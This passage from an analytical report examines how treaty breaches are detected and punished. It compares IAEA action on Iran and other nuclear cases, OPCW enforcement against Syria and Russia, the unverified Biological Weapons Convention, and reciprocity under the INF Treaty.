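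In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, even though IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Iran gradually abandoned the limits after the American sanctions returned, and governments later cited these breaches against it.

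### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerns undeclared material and activities at several sites and names three of them. The agency linked those three to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Five earlier resolutions, beginning in 2020, had demanded Iran's cooperation, but the Board still postponed its report to the Security Council. DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site.

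The Board based its finding on Iran's failure to explain old uranium traces and missing material, not on the enriched uranium that other governments feared most. Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The Board noted this stock with concern, but the treaty does not ban enrichment, and Iran had declared the stock to inspectors.

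Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran's envoy to the IAEA later called the timing proof of a hidden agenda behind the resolution, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. The timing is weak evidence that the finding caused the attack, since an operation of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare. The finding may have made attacking less politically damaging, as Thompson's model of sanctions would predict when an international body establishes a breach.

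Whether the strikes count as enforcement of the treaty is debatable. Israel is not a member, and the Security Council did not authorise the strikes. The IAEA's member states had resolved that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law (IAEA, 2025). The National's *Gulf and European states raise big concern over Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) includes a statement from Iran's mission to the United Nations complaining of the attackers' "impunity". However, the strikes did more physical damage to Iran's enrichment plants than two decades of resolutions had, which matters if the purpose was to stop a possible weapons programme.

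The strikes also ended most of the monitoring. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on a procedure for resuming inspections, but that Iran cancelled it in November after another critical Board resolution. Inspectors had been able to measure the uranium stock before the strikes, but afterwards could only estimate where it was. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency believes more than 200 kg of it is at one site.

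### Sanctions that a veto could not stop

Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions on Iran in August 2025, using the "snapback" procedure in the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. Once a party to the deal had complained of significant non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Permanent members can usually veto sanctions, but here they could only veto the continued suspension. The Council adopted no resolution to keep the sanctions suspended, and they returned on 27 September, according to a UN summary of a later Council debate.

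Russia and China called the procedure invalid. They argue that the resolution behind it expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it. Western governments regard the sanctions as binding on every UN member.

The snapback procedure restored the sanctions but did not guarantee that anyone would monitor them. The Council had authorised a panel of experts to do this, but members never approved the candidates. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven members voted for it. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) also reports that the committee responsible for the sanctions had no chair and could not work. Drafters who want to protect sanctions from a veto would therefore also have to protect the appointments and budgets needed to monitor them.

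### Iran in late 2026

A second war began on 28 February 2026 with further attacks on nuclear sites. An interim agreement between the United States and Iran in June raised hopes of inspections, but the two sides understood it differently. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Iran said they could come only after a final deal, according to ABC 10 News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

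On 9 September, fifteen months after the finding, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the report. They also tried to stop the Council from discussing Iran on 27 October, but failed because a veto does not apply to procedural votes. According to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*, Grossi told that meeting that remote monitoring had found no sign of repairs at the bombed sites. He added that nothing could replace access.

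In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, which does not prove that Iran had a weapons programme. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes the agency's proposal for a gradual return of inspectors, who had worked only at the Bushehr power plant. Later that month, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation insisted that the IAEA must condemn the strikes before demanding access, as JNS's *Iran* reports.

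Iran also claims that information from inspections could guide new attacks, according to Okaz's *إيران تتحدى الوكالة الذرية وترفض تفتيش منشآتها النووية*. This is an acute case of the transparency-security trade-off. Iran has other reasons to refuse inspections, including a wish to hide what remains of its stock, but its fear is grounded in the fact that it has already been attacked. A wider political settlement is also unlikely to bring the inspectors back soon. Donald Trump told reporters around the start of December that he was not seeking an agreement with Iran, according to 24 Chasa's *Тръмп*.

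### Proof, threat, alliance or vulnerability

| Case | Evidence of a breach | Main response | Position of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspectors found secret enrichment | Embargo and forced dismantlement | Defeated in war, with no protector |
| Iraq, 2003 | None of a revived nuclear programme | Invasion | Weak after years of sanctions |
| North Korea, 1993–94 | Samples contradicted its declaration | Council appeal, then fuel and reactors | Able to devastate Seoul |
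| South Korea, 2004 | Its own admission | Statement of concern | US ally, with tiny quantities |
| Iran, 2003–15 | Undeclared sites and activities | Sanctions, then a deal | No permanent member willing to veto sanctions |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Unexplained traces and missing material | Bombing, restored sanctions, late referral | Exposed to air attack, but Russia and China shield it in the Council |

Proof of a breach does little to explain how severe the response was. South Korea admitted its breach and received the mildest response, while Iraq received the harshest in 2003, when inspectors had found nothing. Proof mattered more for official referral from the IAEA Board to the UN Security Council, which is how Iran's case reached the Council in 2006 after its secret sites were discovered. Proof may also have helped persuade governments that had no quarrel with Iran, but the voting records do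 not include their reasons.

The threat a programme posed is a better guide to whether anyone acted. South Korea's experiments produced less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, while Iran had enough material for several weapons if enriched further. But South Korea was also an American ally, so it is hard to tell whether the low threat or the alliance explains how it was treated.

Libya offers a partial test because it had no such ally. In late 2003 it admitted to a much larger weapons effort and let inspectors and American officials help dismantle it. The Board found Libya in non-compliance, but reported this to the Security Council for information only and praised Libya's cooperation. A violator without a powerful ally could thus escape punishment if it gave up its programme. But the Board made no formal finding against South Korea, and either the alliance or the smaller size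 of South Korea's programme could explain the difference.

The effect of alliances is clearer when a great power's relationship with the same violator changes. Russia and China voted to refer Iran in 2006 and against doing so in 2026. By the second vote, Iran's undeclared work was at least as well documented, and Iran had far more enriched uranium. Russia's and China's votes changed mainly because their relations with the West and with Iran had changed. Britain accuses Russia of using Iranian-designed drones and North Korean missiles in Ukraine.

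Pakistan is another example, although it never joined the treaty and so broke only the wider norm. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, restored the aid in 1981 when it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990 after those forces had left, while the programme advanced throughout.

Vulnerability best explains how states were punished. The United States could attack Iraq and Iran at a level of risk it was willing to accept, but it could not do the same with North Korea, so it bargained instead. Vulnerability alone cannot explain why a state becomes a target, since South Korea was also vulnerable, depending on the United States for its defence and being easy to coerce. Governments seem to have wanted to act when the threat was high, and to have used force only when the target was weak enough. With so few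 cases, this is only a plausible reading, and the Iraq war of 2003 fits it only if governments acted on the threat they claimed to see.

The cases provide little evidence about how state primacy affects enforcement, because governments ran nearly all of the programmes. The exception is South Korea, where blaming individual scientists may have made leniency easier to justify.

### The threats that worked

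Sanctions on existing nuclear programmes usually fail. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller examined whether the threat of sanctions had kept other states from starting programmes, a success that a count of imposed sanctions would miss.

In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries that traded in sensitive nuclear technology without adequate safeguards. Governments that relied on American trade, loans or arms then knew they might lose them if they started a weapons programme. Miller found that states dependent on the United States became less likely to start one after this change. Most of the states that still did so either had few American ties to lose, as Libya did, or had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Sanctions were unlikely to stop governments with few ties, because those governments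 had already accepted the losses.

In the same period, more states also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls. States that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, so they may have less need for a bomb. Protection does not seem to be the whole explanation, because South Korea and Taiwan both pursued weapons in the 1970s when they doubted American protection, and both backed down when the United States threatened to withdraw support.

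Given Miller's result, the Board's leniency toward South Korea in 2004 should be read alongside the private pressure the United States had put on the country three decades earlier. An alliance can therefore shield a state from public punishment while making private threats against it more effective.

### Treaty membership as a signal

Eighteen states other than the five recognised nuclear powers have actively sought nuclear weapons since 1940, nine of them while members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kaplow asked whether other governments treat a state that pursues nuclear weapons more leniently if its earlier conduct suggests that it broadly supports non-proliferation.

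Kaplow measured that support by membership in 22 agreements, including regional bans and rules on the physical protection of nuclear material. Membership in a strict agreement helps distinguish keen supporters from reluctant ones, while membership in an undemanding one reveals little because almost any state will join. His statistical model estimates both how informative each agreement is and how strongly each state supports non-proliferation, and it adjusts for some states being eligible for fewer agreements than others.

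He then compared about 30,000 observations from 1957 to 2001, each pairing a possible punisher with a state that had a weapons programme or nuclear weapons in a given year. The possible punisher threatened or imposed sanctions in about 0.6% of them, and considered or carried out an attack on nuclear facilities in 0.1%. A higher score made both less likely. Among pairs with at least some real risk of punishment, raising the score from one standard deviation below the mean to one above reduced the chance of sanctions by about 9 percentage points, and the chance that a state considered an attack by about 10. Governments were also less likely to punish states whose scores were similar to their own.

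Across Kaplow's four models of sanctions, the odds of sanctions against a Non-Proliferation Treaty member with a weapons programme were roughly four to eight times those for a non-member. This suggests that breaking a formal promise makes sanctions more likely, as legal scholars would expect. But the non-members include Israel, India and Pakistan, which either had powerful friends or were hard to coerce, so the treaty may not explain the whole difference.

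The evidence on alliances is weaker. An alliance with a nuclear power clearly reduced the risk of sanctions in only one of four models, and the risk that another state would consider an attack in only one of four others. Kaplow also cannot show what triggers actual bombing, because there were too few attacks on nuclear facilities to analyse. His data end before the North Korean tests and the main events in Iran.

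Kaplow thinks governments use treaty membership to judge whether a violator is dangerous and whether mild pressure would work. But the treaties a state joins may also reflect its general political alignment, which could itself affect how governments respond. He reduces this problem by controlling for votes in the UN General Assembly, which capture part of that alignment but not private dealings between governments. Under either explanation, two states that commit the same breach cannot expect the same response.

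### Whose interest enforcement serves

Critics argue that the system protects the nuclear powers' advantage. The five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty may keep their weapons and face no penalty for disarming slowly, yet they help decide which other states to punish. In 2008, supplier countries exempted India from export rules that had kept it out of most nuclear trade, although India had built nuclear weapons outside the treaty. The United States leads much of the enforcement, but in Kaplow's data it fell from 27th in the world in 1990 to 111th in 2010 in support for non-proliferation agreements, largely because other states joined more of them.

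But this self-interest is why anyone enforces the treaty at all. Each nuclear power loses influence and safety when another state gets the bomb, even if that state is an ally. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the treaty together during the Cold War for this reason. In terms of the sanctioners' dilemma, an unpunished breach harms the nuclear powers enough to make punishing it worthwhile. Many weaker states also benefit from enforcement, because a neighbour's bomb would threaten them most. In June 2026, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates were among the states that accused Iran of breaching its obligations.

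The Security Council's record supports the reply, at least while the five permanent members still agreed. Russia and China voted for sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010 and on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. If the argument is right, enforcement should weaken when a permanent member values its friendship with a violator more than it fears the violator's weapons. Russia's veto in 2024 ended the panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea for 14 years, and a veto of the Iran panel followed in 2026.

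A system that serves a shared interest can still be unfair, and unfairness can make it harder to enforce. A government that sees the rules as a great-power privilege has less reason to support sanctions or enforce them at its own borders. After the North Korea panel ended, like-minded countries set up a monitoring team outside the United Nations. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions a similar team as an option for Iran. Such a team does not need Russia's or China's consent, but it cannot require any country to act on its findings.

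## Chemical and biological weapons

The same inspectorate covered all the nuclear cases inside the treaty, so we cannot learn from them how governments respond to a breach when nobody inspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, provide better evidence because only the first has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Both conventions ban a whole class of weapons for every member, including the great powers, and both have about 190 members.

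### How the OPCW inspects

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention declares any chemical weapons it holds, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle listed chemicals. The lists run from nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, to phosgene, which plastics makers use in bulk. The lists determine only what a state must declare. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including chlorine, which waterworks can legally use to treat water.

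Routine inspections are cooperative visits in which inspectors compare what they see with what the state has declared. The American Chemical Society counts over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. By then inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that members had declared. These inspections are unlikely to find a secret plant that a government has left out of its declaration.

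Challenge inspections were meant to close this gap. Any member state can demand an inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member state. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival and has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 elected members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment or lock away papers, which eases the transparency-security trade-off, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

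No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. For years, the United States accused Iran of breaking the convention but did not request one. Governments may hesitate because a team that finds nothing will seem to clear the accused, a request may reveal what their spies have learned, and the target can demand an inspection in return. The sanctioners' dilemma therefore arises at the detection stage, because the convention's strongest legal power depends on one government's willingness to start a confrontation.

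The OPCW can also investigate an alleged attack, and the International Peace Institute (2017) reports that the OPCW can send a team in under 24 hours. In Syria, the OPCW and its members had to invent new procedures as the war went on.

### Syria from 2013 to 2018

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta. UN inspectors who were already in the city confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad and threatened air strikes. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), Syria joined the convention on 14 September to avoid those strikes, under pressure from Washington and from Russia, its main ally. The UN Security Council then unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which demanded the rapid destruction of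 the Syrian programme. The resolution also promised measures if Syria failed to comply, but these would need a second vote, which Russia could veto.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Other countries shipped the declared chemicals out in 2014 and destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. A threat of force and pressure from an ally had led Syria to give up a large arsenal in about a year. But the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors have recorded 26 gaps or contradictions in it since 2014 and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

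Chlorine attacks in Syria began in 2014. An OPCW fact-finding mission could establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. In 2015, the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify the culprits. The team blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the militant group Islamic State for attacks with mustard agent. When Western governments proposed sanctions based on these findings in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them. Later that year, the team blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed every attempt to renew the team's mandate. Identifying the culprits led to no punishment from the Council, and it gave Russia, Syria's protector, a reason to shut down the team.

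The United States twice struck Syria over chemical attacks without authorisation from the Security Council. On 4 April 2017, an attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Three days later, before the joint team had reached a verdict, American ships fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base that Washington said the aircraft had taken off from. On 7 April 2018, a chlorine attack killed 43 people in the town of Douma. One week later, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to the chemical programme.

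*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States, Britain and France should have demanded an inspection instead of bombing Syria in 2018. It also questions their choice of one of the three targets, the Barzah research centre, which OPCW inspectors had visited twice in 2017 and where they had reported no breach. A challenge inspection would have been lawful and might have revealed more about such a site, but it would not have punished anyone, and access could have been slow. The OPCW's fact-finding team needed two weeks to reach Douma, which Syrian and Russian forces controlled.

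The 2017 strike did not stop the chemical attacks, since the Douma attack came a year later. The evidence on the larger strike of 2018 is mixed. By January 2026 the OPCW had identified the perpetrators of seven attacks, none of them after Douma. But the United States alleged another chlorine attack in May 2019. The Syrian government was also winning the war by 2018 and may have had less use for chemical weapons.

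### How Syria lost its vote

With the Security Council blocked, Western governments took the question of blame to the OPCW's Conference, where every member has one vote and none has a veto. In June 2018 the Conference decided by 82 votes to 24 that the OPCW itself should identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In its first report, issued in April 2020, the new investigation team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the village of Latamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW's staff had never before formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

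The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps in its first declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its right to vote and to hold office in the OPCW. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China and Iran voted against. No member had faced such a penalty before, according to Newsday (2026). The suspension did Syria little material harm, and L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the loss of rights as largely symbolic, though also a political signal.

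| Attack | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013 | Syria joins the convention under threat of air strikes | 24 days |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | US missile strike | 3 days |
| Douma, April 2018 | US, British and French air strikes | 7 days |
| Latamenah, March 2017 | Loss of voting rights | 4 years |

Governments that used or threatened force acted quickly and relied on their own intelligence. The OPCW's response was slow and mild, but it followed a public investigation and 87 countries supported it. The two kinds of response probably have different purposes. A missile strike makes another attack riskier for the violator, while a formal finding makes it harder for other governments to treat the violator as a normal partner.

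### After the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. The inspectors had long suspected that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Syria had declared might belong to its chemical weapons programme. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these sites, along with chemicals and thousands of pages of documents. The inspectorate had known for twelve years that the declaration was false, but it could not show where the missing weapons were while Assad's government controlled access to them.

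Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing all the steps that the Executive Council had demanded. In May 2026 the OPCW still recorded that Syria had completed none of them. But the members had already changed the procedure through the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Council decide "taking into account any progress made" and stated that the case set no precedent. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the Council approved the restoration by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 countries as sponsors. Governments evidently judged Syria's new leaders by their cooperation rather than by whether they had completed the required steps, much as the IAEA's Board had treated Libya.

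In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which Defence24 notes were empty. It was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (The National, 2026) reports that Syria has detained 18 people suspected of involvement in the chemical weapons programme, and that its UN envoy announced preparations for a first trial. Prison sentences would be the most severe penalties anyone in Assad's apparatus has faced for the chemical attacks. They would depend on the OPCW's evidence, but a military victory made the arrests possible. Russia still disputes the findings against the former government.

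Money has since become an obstacle. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW lacks a quarter of its €83 million annual budget and may have to pause its work in Syria. By October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for 2026, according to a weapons expert who spoke to Reuters (*Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, The Times of Israel, 2026). The unpaid €13.6 million would be about two thirds of the shortfall. A government can weaken an inspectorate without a veto by not paying its dues, and the United States fell behind even though it had bombed Syria twice to enforce the same ban.

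### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Ukraine accuses Russian forces of using CS tear gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and into the open, where artillery and drones can hit them. Ukraine has counted more than 14,000 incidents involving CS and other toxic chemicals since 2022, and says soldiers needed medical care in about 3,000 of them.

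In 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from Ukrainian positions contained the tear gas CS, but it did not say who had used it, because its investigation team may name culprits only for attacks in Syria. The OPCW may still give technical help to a member that investigates an attack on its own territory, and Ukraine used this option for one attack, on 20 September 2024. The resulting report, published in November 2026, was the first to link the gas to the Russian military, according to *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026). Investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which they say shows a drone dropping the grenade. Two OPCW-approved laboratories found CS in the samples, and Ukraine traced the type of grenade to a Russian state factory, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention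 the results*.

The laboratory result is independent, but the attribution comes from a country at war with the accused. Russia denies the accusation, and its representative accuses Ukraine of using tear gas and the choking agent chloropicrin, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. A week after the report, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

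Russia has also lost influence in the organisation. On 24 November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia (UA.News, *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*). It had received 65 votes in 2023, one short of what it needed, and 51 in 2025 (TASS, *Russia says OPCW executive council election not above board*). Many governments oppose Russia because of the invasion itself, so the decline does not reflect their reaction to tear gas alone.

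Material penalties have mostly followed Russia's alleged use of poison against individuals. After the 2018 attack on a former spy in England with the nerve agent Novichok, more than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). In late 2025 the European Union had sanctions on 25 individuals and six companies over chemical weapons, according to *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, Russia rejected*. These measures are small compared with the general sanctions over the war in Ukraine.

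The OPCW's Conference has not suspended Russia's rights, although no member can veto a suspension, which needs two thirds of the votes cast. Members may have held back because tear gas is far less deadly than sarin, and because they may fear a confrontation with a nuclear power. The OPCW has also made no finding of its own against Russian forces in Ukraine, whereas it had made one against Syria before the 2021 vote to suspend Syria's rights. If the Conference allowed such a finding and members still took no action, Russia's power would become the more convincing explanation.

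### The Biological Weapons Convention and its complaint route

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It has 189 members but no binding verification system (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Armes biologiques*, 2026). Governments send one another annual reports on their biological work, but nobody checks the reports. A support unit with a handful of staff collects them and organises meetings.

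A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Council may open an investigation unless a veto blocks it, and all members of the convention must cooperate. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack with chemical or biological weapons, as happened at Ghouta. That power does not extend to a secret laboratory that has not yet harmed anyone.

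### The hidden Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug company and concealed weapons research. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

Other governments had one good chance to discover the Soviet weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but it had no right to send inspectors, and Western scientists disagreed about whether the Soviet account was plausible. The answer came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and the organisation's deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved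 to the United States in 1992. Wasil and colleagues treat the case as a failure of a treaty that relied on self-reporting.

The response was mild even after Pasechnik's account. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private, because they did not want to weaken him or endanger other arms agreements. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed to mutual visits, but the visits stopped within a few years and never covered the main Russian military laboratories. Neither Britain nor the United States complained to the Security Council or imposed sanctions over the breach.

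Lack of proof explains why nobody acted in 1980, but not why Britain and the United States were so lenient ten years later, when they believed Pasechnik and still preferred quiet diplomacy. An inspectorate might have changed this by making the evidence public, since governments find it harder to ignore an official finding than a secret they share with one ally. But it might just as easily have produced a report that nobody wanted to act on.

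### Why the biological convention still has no inspectors

After the Soviet revelations, members spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. States would have had to declare certain laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random and investigated suspected breaches on request.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose its defensive research and its companies' trade secrets. Supporters replied that the chemical industry had accepted inspections under similar conditions, and that even imperfect visits would make large-scale production riskier. Both sides may have been right, since a system that catches some cheats can still burden honest states more than they think is justified. The negotiators worked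 by consensus, so the American decision ended the talks.

In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States and Ukraine denied. Consultations that September did not resolve the dispute. Russia then made the first complaint to the Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention and proposed a commission of inquiry. On 2 November the United States, Britain and France voted against the proposal, and ten members abstained. Only Russia and China voted for it, so it would have failed even without a veto.

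Russia continued to make the accusation after the vote. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that in April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's security council, extended it to more than 300 laboratories around the world without producing documented evidence. No standing body can visit these laboratories and clear their owners. An inspectorate would therefore protect innocent governments as well as catch guilty ones, though Russia's rejection of the OPCW's findings suggests that a determined accuser would not accept the result.

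Since 2023, a working group has again been discussing compliance and verification, along with six other subjects. Its August 2026 session made progress on a mechanism to review new science, but only five negotiating days remained to complete the final report, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegations were still divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology. The group can only make recommendations to a conference of all members in 2027.

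### What an inspectorate changes

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have formally blamed and punished a violator, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention never have, as one would expect if monitoring makes enforcement more likely. The change in the handling of Syria also supports this, and is a cleaner comparison because the violator and the weapons stayed the same. Before 2018, findings against Syria went to the Security Council and led to nothing. Afterwards the OPCW made the findings, and its Conference acted on them. But the reform that strengthened the investigators also moved the decision to a body without a veto, so the change cannot be attributed to monitoring alone.

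It is less clear that monitoring makes punishment more severe. The missile strikes of 2017 and 2018 were the harshest response in either field, and the governments that launched them did not wait for inspectors to report.

A ban on biological weapons is also harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons. A military stock of chemical agents weighs hundreds or thousands of tonnes and needs ingredients whose sale leaves records. A biological programme can grow its stock from a single vial, in the same fermenters that make vaccines, and sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. Defensive research uses the same germs, so inspectors may have to judge what scientists intend. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the rejected protocol would have provided, yet Iraq did not admit to producing biological weapons until 1995. Inspection still helped, because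 by then the inspectors had traced imports of far more growth medium than the country's hospitals could use.

The Biological Weapons Convention may therefore lack an inspectorate partly because of the technology it covers. If inspections of biological sites reveal less about weapons and more about trade secrets than inspections of chemical sites do, governments have less reason to pay for them. Weak monitoring and weak enforcement would then share a cause, and adding inspectors would achieve less than the record on chemical weapons suggests.

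The known breaches also differ, since most of the chemical ones were attacks, which leave victims and samples, while the Soviet biological breach was hidden production. The OPCW's advantage shrinks if we compare only cases of hidden production. From 2014, its inspectors documented the gaps in Syria's declaration, far faster than anyone could prove the Soviet breach, but they found the missing munitions only after the government fell.

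Russia's treatment under the chemical convention is easier to compare with the Soviet case than Syria's is, because Russia is a nuclear power, as the Soviet Union was, while Syria is a weak state. Russia has faced public condemnation, sanctions on individuals and defeats in elections to the convention's executive council over its alleged chemical attacks, more than the Soviet Union faced for a vast biological programme. But relations with the West also differ, since Western governments wanted Gorbachev to succeed in 1990 and are arming Russia's opponent in 2026.

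## Nuclear arms limits and cyber norms between rival powers

The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in response to a sarin attack, but no government would fire missiles at Russia for using tear gas. Russia, China and the United States can each retaliate against an attack, veto Security Council action and answer trade sanctions with their own. When one of them breaks an agreement with another, the injured side has few ways to respond without serious harm to itself. The least harmful is usually to stop complying as well.

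### Enforcement by reciprocity

If one party to a two-party treaty materially breaches it, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties entitles the other to suspend or end it. The sanctioners' dilemma mostly disappears because the injured state needs no help from others, and its response relieves it of the burden of its own restraint instead of adding a new one.

Suppose two rivals sign a treaty under which each gains 5 units of benefit a year from the other's restraint and loses 3 from its own, for a net gain of 2. A state that cheats gains an extra 3 a year until the other side leaves the treaty, then loses the 2 a year that the treaty was worth to it. If the other side leaves after one year, these losses cancel the cheater's extra gain within a year and a half. If it leaves after five years, the cheater has gained an extra 15, which takes seven and a half years to cancel.

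Reciprocity deters a state only if it values the other side's restraint. If the injured side responds to a violation by leaving, it ends the norm that reciprocity is meant to protect. Suspending only some commitments is less drastic and gives the violator a chance to return to compliance.

### The INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory around the clock, Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and both could visit declared bases at short notice. But the treaty allowed inspections for only 13 years, so they ended in 2001.

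American intelligence agencies therefore had to detect the later Russian breach on their own. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile could not fly 500 km. It also accused the United States of a breach because it believed launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire banned missiles.

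The United States tried talks, and in December 2017 it restricted exports to two Russian companies that had worked on the missile. Russia deployed the missile anyway. In December 2018 the United States, with the support of its NATO allies, gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Both countries suspended the treaty in February 2019, and the American withdrawal took effect that August, five years after the public accusation.

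A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) treats such delay as typical. It argues that the United States seldom acts on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that the country keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The delay gave Russia time to move from testing the missile to deploying it. But leaving the treaty in 2014 would have freed Russia to deploy the missile openly and given up any chance of negotiating a return to compliance.

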